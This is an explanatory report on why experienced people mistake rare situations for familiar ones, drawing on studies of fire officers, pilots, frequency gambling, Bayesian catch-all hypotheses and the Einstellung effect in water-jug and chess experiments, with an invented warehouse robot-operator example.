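# When experts mistake an unusual situation for a familiar one

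## What expert recognition is and what counts as misreading a case

People who have done a job for years judge most situations by their similarity to earlier ones. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition in chess players, fire officers, nurses and pilots, and have often found it fast and good. One characteristic failure occurs when a rare event looks so much like a common one that an experienced person mistakes it for the common one and acts accordingly.

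Imagine an operator who remotely looks after a dozen warehouse robots. One arm halts over a bin, and a request for help appears on her screen. The warehouse has switched to a glossy wrapping, and the reflections have thrown off the arm's estimate of where the parcel lies. The operator has seen hundreds of arms halt because two parcels were wedged together, so she takes this for another jam and orders a retry within a couple of seconds. The retry drives the gripper into the side of the bin. The camera picture showed the parcels lying well apart, which never happens in a jam, but she saw no reason to check.

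The arm in this example runs on a learned policy, meaning a controller that engineers train on data instead of programming by hand. An older industrial robot repeats a series of positions that a programmer specified. A learned policy takes in camera images and other inputs, such as joint angles, and turns them into the next small movement, many times during a single grasp. The training data often come from people who steer the robot through the task repeatedly while a computer records the images and movements. Training then adjusts the policy until it produces similar movements in similar scenes. An arm controlled this way can handle parcels that no programmer described. When it goes wrong, it may move oddly or halt without giving a fault code, and the operator has to work out the cause from the camera images.

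Takeover is the moment when a human assumes control of a robot, or directs it, after its autonomy fails or seems about to fail. The operator may only press "retry" or click on the parcel to pick up next, or she may steer the arm by hand until it is clear. The robot's software can request a takeover, or the operator can notice trouble and step in unasked. She may have been busy with another robot until then, and she sees only what the cameras cover. Before she can choose a command, she has to settle on an explanation of what has happened. Her commitment time is the time from the first visible sign of trouble until she settles on that explanation, and it was very short in the warehouse example.

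### From cues to action

The standard account of how people decide so quickly came from interviews with fire officers. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers about 32 demanding incidents and identified 156 points at which the officer could have done something else. The researchers had expected commanders under time pressure to narrow their options to two and compare those, but at 127 of the points the officers described no comparison at all. They recognized the type of situation and knew from that what to do. Many did not feel that they had made a decision. Klein and colleagues named their account the recognition-primed decision model.

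Recognition starts with cues such as the colour of the smoke, where the flames show, and how the roof feels underfoot. These cues match a pattern in memory, which is rarely one particular earlier fire (the researchers looked for such comparisons and found three) and is more like a blend of hundreds. According to a later review of the field by Klein (2008), a match gives the person a sense of which cues matter, which goals are plausible, what should happen next, and what people typically do in such a case. The typical action comes to mind first. If it needs checking, the person imagines carrying it out. One rescue commander, faced with an unconscious driver in a crushed car, imagined pushing off the severed roof and lifting the man out. He went through this at least twice, then gave the order. If he had foreseen a problem, he would have changed the plan or moved on to the next most typical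 one, still without comparing two plans.

The expectations can expose a misreading, which the mental check cannot do. A commander who has water on the seat of a fire expects the smoke to turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. If it stays dark, he has reason to think the fire is somewhere else. In Klein's diagram of the model, a violated expectation leads the person to reassess the situation. The mental check doesn't test the reading, because the person takes the reading for granted when imagining the action. The warehouse operator could have imagined her retry with great care and found no problem, because she would have pictured a jammed bin, where the retry would have worked.

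One of the 1988 incidents includes both a misreading and its correction. An officer led his crew into a burning house, found what seemed to be the seat of the fire at the rear, and put water on it. The water had less effect than it should have. He backed off and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense. Klein and colleagues thought it more likely that he had reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which in his experience went together. Their explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from a story told afterwards.

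The researchers acknowledged several limits to the study. They relied on officers' memories, did not formally check whether two coders would classify a decision the same way, and sometimes suggested an alternative when an officer could think of none. They presented the model as a hypothesis they had not confirmed. Klein has since pointed to replications and to an experiment in which the first moves that came to chess players' minds were much better than chance. A more important limit for this report is that this founding study of fast expert recognition did not time recognition itself. The officers estimated that they made most of their decisions in under a minute, but those estimates cover choosing an action and exclude the time they took to form a picture of the situation.

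### What counts as misrecognition

Misrecognition is mistaking a situation for a familiar kind and acting, or preparing to act, on that mistake. A passing thought that leads to neither does not count. The officer at the basement fire got his crew out, but he still misrecognised the fire, because he took it for an ordinary one at the back of the house and fought it as one. An expert can misrecognise a situation without being careless, because a wrong match feels like a right one. Kahneman, a leading critic of expert intuition, and Klein, one of its leading defenders, agree in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that no subjective marker separates correct intuitions from faulty ones.

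Some other failures look like misrecognition from outside. The simplest is not knowing what is happening. One incident in the fire study was a blaze at an oil pumping station, where a huge tank had ruptured in midwinter and sent up flames more than 50 feet high. Fire companies from six small towns came, and none of their chiefs had seen anything like it. They spent two days trying to work out what to do, took the third off to plan, and needed a week and outside consultants to contain the fire. "Our heads were like stone," one commander said. They did not misrecognise the fire, because they had nothing to mistake it for. They were also slow, argued over their options and called for help, as people tend to do when they know they don't understand a situation, whereas misrecognition shows none of these signs.

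A slip of the hand occurs in carrying out an action rather than in recognizing the situation. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) defines a slip as doing an action that one does not intend. An operator who correctly sees a jam, means to press "retry" and hits "release" has slipped. If she had pressed "retry" on purpose for a jam that wasn't there, she would have made what the psychologist James Reason calls a mistake, in which the action goes according to plan but the plan is inadequate. In a passage quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, Reason says that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips. That makes sense, because someone who makes a mistake does what she meant to do, so she doesn't see the mismatch that can alert her to a slip. A log of commands will not always show which of the two occurred. A pilot who shuts down the wrong engine may have misjudged which one was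 failing or reached for the wrong lever.

A reasonable guess that turns out wrong is the hardest case for the definition. Suppose a second operator sees the same halted arm and thinks that it is probably a jam, that a retry takes little effort, and that she will look properly if the arm stops again. She presses the same button at the same moment as the first operator did. She is knowingly doing what Reason calls "frequency gambling", which means settling an ambiguous case in favour of what has occurred most often. If she is wrong, she still has not misrecognised the situation, because she never treated the question as closed. She differs from the first operator in what she expects and what she would do next, so anyone who studies these errors has to ask people for their explanation, or watch where they look, as well as record what they press.

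Sometimes the screen shows no discriminating cue, meaning no observable sign that is much more likely under one explanation than under the other. Someone who then confidently settles on the familiar explanation has misrecognised the case by the definition, even though nobody could have done better on the evidence. A fair test of experts therefore needs cases in which a discriminating cue was visible.

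It also follows that a bad result is weak evidence of a bad decision. In *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, Orasanu and Martin (1998) of NASA give the example of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can push a landing aircraft off its path. Two crews may both decide to land in it, and only one may land safely. Redundant systems can also keep a poor decision from causing harm, and events can overwhelm a crew that decided well. Accident files hold only the flights that ended badly, and Orasanu and Martin concede that nobody knows how often crews made the same choice in similar conditions without an accident.

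### Wrong picture or wrong choice

A person can also read a situation correctly and then choose badly. Another commander in the fire study had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a highway sign. He considered a standard harness but rejected it because it fastens from the front and she was face down. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason. After failing to find a simple way to adapt the strap, he thought of using the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. All this took less than a minute. But a ladder belt is made to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and as the crew lowered the woman, she slid out of it into the arms of a second crew that happened to be on a ladder below. Afterwards he realised that a plain rope would have worked. He understood her position accurately throughout, but he chose the wrong equipment and misjudged how it would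 behave.

Orasanu and Martin base their account of pilot error on the distinction between errors of situation assessment, in which the crew misinterprets the problem and so solves the wrong one, and errors in choosing a course of action, in which the crew understands the problem but chooses the wrong response. Misrecognition is only one kind of assessment error, since Orasanu and Martin also count misjudging the level of risk or the time available. For example, a crew can know that it is flying towards a thunderstorm and still underestimate the storm's severity.

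They also argue that assessment errors are easier to establish than errors in choosing an action. In principle there is a fact about what was wrong with the aircraft, whereas two alternative airports may each have advantages. This helps research on misrecognition, because an experimenter who has planted the fault knows the right answer. In practice the two kinds of error can be hard to separate. If recognising a situation also supplies the action, as in the recognition-primed model, the two steps in Orasanu and Martin's scheme become one, and an investigator who knows only the action must infer how the person understood the situation. For example, the most common pattern they found in 37 airline accidents that American investigators had traced to crews was carrying on with the original plan when conditions called for another. A crew may do this because it has not recognised the change, because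 it has recognised it but underrates the danger, or because it wants to arrive on time.

### Who counts as an expert

Whether experts misrecognise situations more or less often than novices depends partly on how a study defines an expert, and definitions vary. Chess has the cleanest measure, a rating based on wins and losses against other rated players, and few other fields have anything like it. Kahneman and Klein report that researchers who study professionals at work mostly rely on the judgement of peers. A fire officer, for example, counts as an expert if colleagues say that a fire would have spread less had that officer been there. The fire study used length of service and rank. Its 26 officers averaged 23 years of service, none had fewer than 12, and 16 were chiefs, but it had no novices for comparison. Studies of pilots and doctors often use the licence or post a person holds, or hours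 flown.

These measures pick out different people. A rating reflects results, years and hours reflect exposure, and a licence shows that someone once passed a threshold. Kahneman and Klein note that peers can tell highly competent decision makers from mediocre ones with the same amount of experience. If researchers select experts by results, they will tend to leave out people who are often fooled by look-alike cases, at least where such cases affect the results, and the remaining experts will look resistant to them. Selecting by hours keeps those people in. Two experiments could therefore produce opposite findings about "experts" that both fit the same account of how minds work.

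Kahneman and Klein add that noticing when a situation is anomalous is one of the marks of expertise. That may well be true, but using it to choose participants would exclude anyone who missed the anomaly from the expert group, making it impossible to test whether experience can mislead. Exposure is the better measure for that purpose, provided that one also asks what people were exposed to. Kahneman and Klein call expertise "fractionated" because it varies between tasks in the same field. Weather forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail, and auditors may be good at assessing accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The chiefs at the pumping station were in effect novices in that setting. A robot operator with 2,000 hours at the desk might have cleared the same jam several thousand times and met only four or five other faults, which her hours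 alone would not show.

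## Why betting on the familiar case is often right and sometimes wrong

When a robot arm stops, an operator who first suspects a jam will usually be right, because most stops are jams. The psychologist James Reason built a theory of error around bets of this kind. In *A design for a fallible machine*, a chapter of his 1990 book on human error, he asks what sort of device could handle information correctly most of the time but occasionally give the wrong answers typical of people. He sketches a device with no faulty part, in which the same processes produce both right and wrong answers.

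### Similarity matching and frequency gambling

In *Decision Making in the Real World*, a talk for pilots, Reason divides the mind into a small conscious workspace, which is powerful but slow and effortful, and a store of knowledge, which is fast, effortless and has no known limit. Grant (1997), in *Cognitive Architecture for Modelling Human Error in Complex Dynamic Tasks*, explains that each item in the store has a level of activation and produces a thought or an action when that level passes a threshold.

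Similarity matching activates items that fit the current cues, even partially. If someone asks what barks, wags its tail and is man's best friend, all the cues match "dog". If someone asks for the names of four-legged animals, hundreds fit equally well, including the tapir, but people tend to start with dog, cat, horse and cow. In Reason's account, this is because frequency gambling favours the animals that people have met most often. Conscious reasoning is a third way to reach an answer, but it takes up the conscious workspace.

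The gamble decides the matter when the available information is too thin to single out one answer. The person may be inattentive, may have forgotten something or never known it, or may have a poor view. Reason asked his audience who had said, as Europe went to war, that the lamps were going out and would not be lit again in their lifetime. He predicted that most of them would think of Winston Churchill. The speaker was Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary in 1914. The remark would suit either man, but people have met far more quotations from Churchill. (This was a prediction on a slide, and Reason gives no count of the answers.)

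Context matters as well as frequency. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason describes a children's game with a series of questions whose answers are oak, croak, joke, cloak and smoke. The last question is what you call the white of an egg, and the vast majority of people answer "yolk". They know better, but the rhymes have prepared them for that word, and they seldom use the word "albumen". A run of jams in one shift might similarly prepare an operator for another jam. Reason also mentions train drivers who occasionally see a red signal as green where it has always been green before. He writes that people doing a well-practised task sometimes accept "a crude match to what is expected".

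In this theory people mostly make the bet without knowing it, unlike the second warehouse operator, who knew that she was guessing.

Two groups have implemented parts of the theory as computer programs. One program answered general-knowledge questions, and Grant reports that its errors matched people's errors well. The other, COSIMO, simulates the operator of a complex system such as a nuclear power plant. It stores each type of accident with its usual symptoms, the appropriate actions and how often the operator has met it. It scores the accident types by similarity and frequency, and acts on one that scores high enough. To simulate an operator who clings to a diagnosis after the evidence has turned against it, the builders gave frequency more weight and raised the score a hypothesis must reach. The program made the error only because they had changed these settings, and Grant would like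 a principled account of what would change them in a real operator. COSIMO is evidence that these processes could produce the error, but much weaker evidence that they do so in people.

Reason's rule of choosing the most frequent match may also be too simple. Grant compares it with ACT-R, a general model of thinking by the psychologist John Anderson, in which the choice also depends on the current goal, how well a response has worked before and the effort already made. Choosing by frequency alone leaves out how much harm a wrong answer would do.

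### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the robots in a warehouse stop 1,000 times, 950 times because of a jam and 50 because of a new fault, such as the one the glossy wrapping caused. The operator has two cues. Cue A, which she sees at once, is that the gripper has halted low in the bin. It appears in 90% of jams and 60% of new faults. Cue B, which she has to look for, is that the force sensor in the arm's wrist reads close to zero. A jammed parcel usually pushes back, so cue B appears in only 5% of jams, but in 70% of new faults. Assume the two cues occur independently within each kind of stop.

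Cue A appears in 855 jams and 30 new faults, so when the operator sees it and knows nothing else, the chance of a new fault is 30 in 885, or 3.4%. If she calls all of these stops jams, she will be right 96.6% of the time, and no use of cue B could improve that score.

The score doesn't account for how serious each error is. If a missed new fault counts as a loss of 20 and an unneeded check as a loss of 1, three policies compare as follows for the 885 stops with cue A.

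| Policy | Unneeded checks | New faults missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every stop as a jam | 0 | 30 | 600 |
| Check every stop | 855 | 0 | 855 |
| Check only when cue B is present | about 43 | 9 | about 223 |

Betting on the familiar case takes less effort than checking everything, so an operator without cue B would be right to bet. With cue B, she can do much better than she would by always betting on the familiar case or by checking everything.

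Both cues appear together in about 43 jams and 21 new faults. A jam is more likely, at about 67%, but the operator should still check. If she doesn't, she has a one-in-three chance of losing 20, an average loss of 6.6, whereas checking loses only 1. With these losses, a check is worthwhile once the chance of a new fault exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Cue A alone leaves the chance slightly below that threshold, and adding cue B raises it far above. An operator who sees both cues and retries at once has picked the more likely explanation but wrongly acts as though it were certain.

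Using cue B is the cheapest of the three policies as long as a missed fault costs between about 2 and 90 times as much as a check, so the case for it does not depend much on the figure of 20. The case for betting on a jam when only cue A is known is more fragile. If new faults rose from 50 to 70 in every 1,000 stops, checking every stop with cue A would become slightly cheaper than checking none, at 837 against 840. The right bet depends on how common the faults are now, but people gamble on the frequencies they have met in the past. An operator who learned the job before the wrapping changed would not feel that the odds had shifted.

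Orasanu and Martin also apply Reason's term to choices of action. A crew that has often landed safely in bad conditions, as crews in Alaska do, expects to succeed again, and in many cases it will. Orasanu and Martin cite Sitkin's argument that people who have had only good experiences have no baseline for telling when things are getting worse. The operator has a similar problem if a retry sometimes happens to clear the new fault. She will remember those stops as jams and overestimate how common jams are.

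The table also assigns no penalty to checking cue B. If each check carried a penalty of more than about 0.43, it would be better to call every stop a jam, so a cue buried three menus deep may not be worth checking. People may also stop checking when it never seems to help. Orasanu and Martin cite a study of mid-air collisions by Schuch, who concluded that experienced pilots became desensitized after many uneventful flights and stopped scanning the sky. We cannot tell from collision records how many experienced pilots kept scanning.

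### Why the familiar answer comes quickly

Evidence often arrives gradually, and the operator has to decide when she has seen enough. *Sequential sampling models in cognitive neuroscience* (2016) reviews models in which people gather noisy information until it reaches a threshold, then respond. Many of these models build on the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

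The test is easiest to follow in log-odds, because a given piece of evidence adds or subtracts the same amount however sure the person already is. A 95% chance of a jam means odds of 19 to 1, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 19, which is 2.944. Even odds give 0, and a 99% chance gives 4.595.

Suppose two people each settle on an explanation once they are 99% sure of it. The first knows how common jams are and starts out 95% sure of a jam, so she needs another 1.65 units of evidence. The second doesn't know how common they are, so he starts at 50% and needs 4.60. If both take in evidence at the same rate, the first will identify a jam in a little over a third of the time the second needs, only because she started closer to 99%.

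When the stop is a new fault, she has to overcome her initial leaning toward a jam, so she needs 7.54 units of evidence to become 99% sure of the new fault, while the second person again needs 4.60. She also starts close to the threshold for a jam, so a short run of misleading evidence can carry her over it. If the evidence comes in small steps, she will settle on a jam in about 19% of new faults, and he will do so in 1%. Over 1,000 stops in the invented warehouse, each of them makes about ten errors. Nearly all of hers are new faults that she takes for jams, while his are mostly jams that he takes for new faults, because jams are so common.

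Cue A adds 0.41 units towards a jam and cue B subtracts 2.64. After both cues, the first person still puts the probability of a jam at 67%, while the second puts it at about 10%. The first person's estimate is accurate. The second is more willing to suspect the new fault only because he overestimates how common it is.

Since missing a new fault does much more harm than an unneeded check, a sensible person would demand more evidence before diagnosing a jam. In *A further test of sequential-sampling models that account for payoff effects*, Diederich compares three ways in which payoffs might affect such decisions. Payoffs could change the distance from the starting point to each threshold, which amounts to demanding more evidence. They could change how fast evidence builds up for one answer, or people could process the payoffs and the stimulus in separate stages.

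Expectation, too, seems to do more than give one answer a head start. Ratcliff and McKoon found that varying the proportions of two stimuli affected both the starting point and the drift rate, which is the rate at which evidence moves a person towards an answer. Dunovan (2014) reports both effects in a task where people had to tell faces from houses after a cue indicated which was more likely. In a rare case, a biased drift rate is more troubling than a head start because it keeps weakening contrary evidence as that evidence arrives, whereas a head start is fixed and enough contrary evidence will overcome it.

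Such a bias may still be reasonable. Hanks, Kiani and Shadlen (2011) had subjects judge the direction of motion in displays whose reliability varied from trial to trial. When a decision takes a long time, that suggests the evidence is poor, so it makes sense to rely more on prior knowledge. The effect of prior probability did grow as the decision went on. In all these experiments, however, people chose between two answers that they knew in advance.

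### When the right explanation is not on the list

The first person in the sequential test gave the new fault only a 5% chance, but enough evidence would have convinced her of it. An operator who isn't considering the new fault at all can't be convinced this way. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, multiplies the probability of each explanation by how likely the evidence would be if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This only redistributes probability among the explanations being considered, so no cue can raise the probability of one that has been left out.

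Evidence of a new fault can even make someone who hasn't considered that fault more confident that the cause is a jam. Suppose she considers only jams, at 95%, and parcels too heavy to lift, at 5%. The force sensor reads close to zero in 5% of jams, as before, but in only 1% of stops with heavy parcels. When she sees that reading, her probability of a jam rises from 95% to 99%. She has reasoned correctly from her list, because the reading is rare in jams but even rarer with heavy parcels.

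Repeated readings near zero could still warn her. If her two explanations covered every case, such a reading should turn up in about 5% of stops. A single one means little, but four such readings in ten stops would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. She could then conclude that her list was missing something, without knowing what it was. The officer at the basement fire was in the same position when he ordered his crew out.

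Philosophers have proposed a more formal remedy: adding "something else" to the list. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* traces this catch-all hypothesis to Abner Shimony. In his account, people reason from the hypotheses that someone has seriously proposed, and the catch-all covers the rest. Each newly proposed hypothesis joins the list, and the catch-all shrinks. Without a catch-all, reasoning by elimination is risky. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* argues that ruling out a theory's rivals does not justify accepting the theory if there are plausible alternatives that nobody has thought of. For example, an operator who rules out a heavy parcel has not shown that there is a jam, because the cause may be something else.

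One difficulty is deciding how much probability to give the catch-all. The operator can count past jams, but she has no record of faults she has never thought of. *The Bayesian “catch-all” factor* (2014) reproduces an exchange with G. A. Barnard in which the statistician L. J. Savage defended the catch-all as good enough for anyone who can honestly regard the unlisted explanations as unlikely. That is easier to do with a machine whose faults engineers have catalogued for decades than with one they altered last week.

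Estimating what readings to expect under the catch-all is even harder. Suppose the operator puts heavy parcels at 4.5% and "something else" at 0.5%, and assumes that an unknown fault would give a reading near zero 70% of the time. A near-zero reading then raises "something else" from 0.5% to 6.8%, above the 4.8% at which a check becomes worthwhile. If she assumes 10% instead of 70%, it rises only to about 1%, and she should retry. Her choice depends on how often an unknown fault would give such a reading, which she doesn't know because the fault is, by definition, unknown.

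She can't avoid this by dropping "something else" as too improbable. Fitelson and Thomason (2008), in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore*, examine the problem of leaving out implausible alternatives when estimating how likely the evidence would be if a theory were false. In the example with the 70% assumption, leaving out the half per cent gives a reading near zero a 1% chance if the stop is not a jam, and including it raises that chance to 7.9%. The reading has a 5% chance if the stop is a jam, so it supports a jam in the first calculation and counts against one in the second.

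A cautious operator could assume that an unknown fault might produce almost any odd reading. She would then check whenever her familiar explanations made a reading unlikely, and would have to accept some false alarms. The philosophers are concerned with how people ought to reason, and whether anyone actually reasons like this is a separate question. A person can also fail to consider an explanation she knows well, if the familiar one came to mind first and drew her attention to the signs that fit it.

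## How a familiar solution blocks a better one

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins showed that five practice problems are enough to stop many people from seeing a simple solution to a later problem. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. A familiar solution comes to mind first and blocks a better one that the person could otherwise have found.

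### Luchins's water jugs

Luchins asked people how they would measure an exact amount of water using three jugs. In the first problem, the jugs hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. Filling the 127-unit jug and then using it to fill the 21-unit jug leaves 106 units. Filling the 3-unit jug from it twice leaves 100. With the jugs labelled A, B and C in that order, the formula is B − A − 2C, which also solves the next four problems.

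The sixth problem has jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The formula works (49 − 23 − 6), but it is much quicker to fill the 23-unit jug and pour off 3. The seventh problem has a similar shortcut. In the eighth, the jugs hold 28, 76 and 3 and the target is 25. The formula gives 42, and only the shortcut (28 − 3) works. Psychologists call this an extinction problem because it is meant to extinguish the habit.

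More than 80% of the participants used the long formula on the problems with two solutions, which did them little harm. But *Inflexibility of Experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that 64% failed the extinction problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had not done the five practice problems.

Luchins and Luchins (1996), in *Einstellungs-Effekte*, gave the same problems to 129 students and compared them with 79 college students from the 1942 study. On the extinction problem, 56% of the earlier students failed, compared with only 6% to 22% in the new groups. Luchins and Luchins suggest that more of the new students were studying mathematics or technical subjects, that schools had come to rely less on drill, and that some students may have read about the jugs in a textbook. The highest failure rate was in a group of 18 people from a military academy, who had 100 seconds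 per problem instead of 150. An effect of time pressure would matter to anyone who has to diagnose a fault in a hurry. However, the students with more time came from a technical institute, so the time limit may not explain the difference.

### A mate in five that hid a mate in three

In 1990 Pertti Saariluoma tested whether a familiar solution could block a better one in chess, using a finish that players had known for years rather than a method learned from five practice problems. In a smothered mate, White gives up the queen to lure a black piece onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then delivers checkmate. Saariluoma gave 12 players four positions that they could win this way, followed by one that also allowed two quicker wins. Ten of the 12 missed both. After practising one of the quicker wins, they found that one but still missed the other.

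In another experiment, Saariluoma gave six players positions with a familiar good move and a less familiar better one. They chose the better move only 11% of the time. When he shifted a single piece so that the familiar move no longer worked, a matched group of six found the better move 69% of the time.

Bilalić and colleagues saw gaps in this evidence. Saariluoma had not checked whether the players who missed a quicker win were able to find it. In the smothered-mate experiment, he had told players to find a checkmate as fast as possible, which discouraged them from looking further once they had found one. Also, few of his players were strong.

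In their first experiment, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 experts, from Candidate Masters to Grand Masters, a position with a smothered mate in five moves and a less familiar mate in three. The players had unlimited time, thought aloud, and knew they were looking for the shortest win. Anyone who missed the three-move mate then saw the position again with one black bishop moved to a square where it prevented the smothered mate but not the shorter one.

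All six Grand Masters found the three-move mate on the first board, as did three of the six International Masters, two of the 11 Masters and none of the 11 Candidate Masters. Everyone who missed it there found it on the second board, so they were capable of solving the problem and had failed only while the smothered mate was available. The Grand Masters' perfect score probably overstates their ability a little, since there were only six of them. A statistical model fitted to all the results estimates an average Grand Master's chance of success at 64%.

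Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter solution. The Grand Masters typically needed another 7 seconds to find it. Those who failed typically searched for 8 or 9 seconds before giving the smothered mate as their answer. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the weaker experts did not fail from lack of effort, since they had searched as long as the players who succeeded.

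That is fair as a comparison between players, but 8 seconds was too short for most of them. On the second board, the Candidate Masters took two minutes on average to find the same mate. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), a later review by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, reports that a separate group of experts who had never seen the first board took 37 seconds. Someone who gives up after 8 seconds would often miss the shorter mate on either board. Part of the harm, then, may come from already having an acceptable answer, which makes it easy to stop. The review also reports that players of similar strength who had seen the first board took 78 seconds on the second, even though they knew the position better. The smothered mate apparently kept distracting them after it had become impossible.

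### How large the effect was

The researchers used chess ratings to express the effect as a loss of skill. The average rating is 1,500, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings spread around the average) of 200 points. A Candidate Master is about three standard deviations above average, a Master four and an International Master five. Bilalić and colleagues gave 24 weaker players only the second board, where the smothered mate was impossible, and looked for the skill level at which they did about as badly as the experts had when it was possible. The table gives the share of players who found the better solution in this experiment and in a second one, which used four other problems.

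| Experts, familiar solution available | First experiment | Second experiment | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters (with Grand Masters in the second) | 50% | 92% | Class A, two deviations above average | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B, one above average | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 35% | Class C, average | 0% | 47% |

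In each row the experts are about three standard deviations stronger than the players who matched them. In an ordinary game, someone that much weaker has almost no chance of winning.

The first experiment alone would be weak evidence for this figure. The 13% in Class B is one player out of eight, and the bottom row compares zero with zero, which cannot establish a distance. The second experiment is better evidence because each player attempted four problems. But a familiar idea does not always lower performance by three standard deviations. On an easier fifth problem in the second experiment, every expert found the best move despite the familiar one.

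Other experts underestimated the effect. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 players, most of them around Master strength, and asked how many people at each level would find the shorter mate. The players predicted 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the true figures were 50%, 18% and 0%. One of them said "No Master would miss" it. For the second experiment they predicted 97%, 89% and 73%, which was close for the strongest players but about twice the true figure for Candidate Masters. They had seen the answer before they guessed, and a solution tends to look obvious once one knows it. A supervisor who reviews an operator's mistake and already knows its cause is in much the same position.

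### Ordinary positions and an outdated exception

Smothered mate is unusually memorable, and in the first experiment the two solutions began with the same move. In the second, the researchers used more ordinary positions in which the two solutions began with different moves. They asked 36 new experts to find the best move within five minutes. In one position, the natural choice is a knight check that wins material, but giving up the queen forces checkmate two moves later.

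Stronger players were more likely to see the best move at once. Grand Masters and International Masters did so in 50% of cases, Masters in 25% and Candidate Masters in 9%. Stronger players who missed it at first were also more likely to find it later. In the three problems where anyone saw the best move at once, Grand Masters and International Masters who had missed it found it later in 11 of 12 cases, Masters in 13 of 24 and Candidate Masters in 11 of 32. Again, the players who failed had searched for about as long as those of the same rank who succeeded.

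In the third experiment, familiar knowledge could lead players to reject a good move. Twelve specialists in a particular opening saw three positions in a row. In the first, Black's best plan is to push a certain pawn. In the second, a white bishop stands on a different square and the push fails, an exception that all the specialists knew. In the third, the bishop is still on that square, but a white knight has moved too far away to help, so the push works again.

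Everyone solved the first two positions. Four of the five Grand Masters solved the third, but none of the seven other players did. Most players mentioned the pawn push and then dismissed it. They kept treating the bishop as a warning, as it had reliably been before, even though the knight's move had made it irrelevant. The best players were dissatisfied with the alternatives as well, so they went back to the push and examined it properly.

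This experiment comes closer than the hidden mate to showing an expert misreading a situation, because the players in effect mistook the third position for the second. It is also the weakest of the three experiments, because nobody saw the third position without the other two, so the influence of the exception can't be separated from the difficulty of the problem.

### Where the players looked

Players who failed to find the shorter mate said they had looked for it. To find out where such players were looking, Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two new groups of Candidate Masters, one for each version of the original board. They chose three squares that mattered only for the smothered mate and four that mattered only for the shorter one, and measured how long the players looked at each set.

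None of the players who had the smothered mate available found the shorter mate. They believed they were searching for alternatives, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate, and they spent little time on the others. Everyone in the group without a smothered mate found the shorter mate. They divided their attention evenly at first and settled on the right squares shortly before announcing the answer.

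Bilalić and colleagues argue that a person's first idea directs her attention towards whatever fits it, so she finds more support for the idea and believes she has considered the matter with an open mind. If they are right, telling her to look again may not help much. The warehouse operator could study her camera picture again but look only at the gripper, and miss how far apart the parcels lay. Requiring more evidence before she decides would not solve the problem either if most of it came from the same part of the picture.

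The eye movements fit this account but do not prove it. A player who hasn't thought of a second solution has little reason to look at the squares it would involve, so where players look could be a result of being stuck as well as a cause.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of 17 experts and 17 unrated club players on boards where one corner resembled a familiar checkmate but the best move was elsewhere. On one board the familiar move was good but not best, and eight players in each group chose it. All 16 kept looking at that corner throughout. The nine experts who chose a better move gradually looked away from it but often glanced back, apparently to work out how their move would affect the pieces there. The total time a person spends looking at something therefore does not show whether she is stuck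 on it.

Sheridan and Reingold also measured how soon players first looked at the familiar corner. Across the four test boards, experts took about 0.4 seconds on average and novices about 0.7. This supports the idea that experience helps people find a familiar pattern sooner. It is weaker evidence of how soon they commit to a move, because the experts then rejected the familiar move on three of the boards.

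### Why stronger players are caught less often

Reason's frequency gambling could suggest that the effect should grow with experience, since an expert has met the common pattern more often than anyone else. Among these chess experts it shrank. Bilalić and colleagues also showed the first board to some players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the shorter mate, so the weaker players were not protected by knowing less. (There are experiments in which novices beat experts, but they use different kinds of task.)

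Three theories of memory offer explanations. In chunking theory, players store familiar groups of pieces as single units, called chunks. In its successor, template theory, some chunks grow into templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. Chunks and templates are linked in memory to suitable moves. Because smothered mate turns up in many settings, a player has many chunks that lead to it, and it comes to mind easily.

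In Anderson's ACT-R theory, people use productions, which are rules of the form "if the position looks like this, do that". A production grows stronger each time it succeeds, and people apply the strongest one that fits the situation. In Gordon Logan's instance theory, people store a separate trace of every past case. When a new case appears, these traces race to be retrieved, and a solution with many traces will usually win.

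All three theories explain why smothered mate comes to mind first. They can also explain why it doesn't stop Grand Masters from finding the shorter mate, assuming they have met that mate often enough to recall it within a few seconds. The second chess experiment is harder to explain, because the strongest players often saw the supposedly less familiar move first. If the strength or number of memory traces determined which move players saw first, it should have been the familiar one.

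Bilalić and colleagues think template theory explains this best, because it holds that strong players can store patterns in enough detail for the exact position of one piece to call up a rare solution. They point to memory experiments in which players' recall changed when researchers shifted part of a position or replaced it with its mirror image. That would not happen if players remembered only the pieces' positions relative to one another.

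This argument is reasonable, though Gobet helped create template theory. He and his colleagues accept that the other two theories could probably explain the result with some additions. The result may also have a simpler explanation, because the researchers called a solution familiar if an average player was more likely to spot it, and a move that is rare for an average player may be familiar to a Grand Master.

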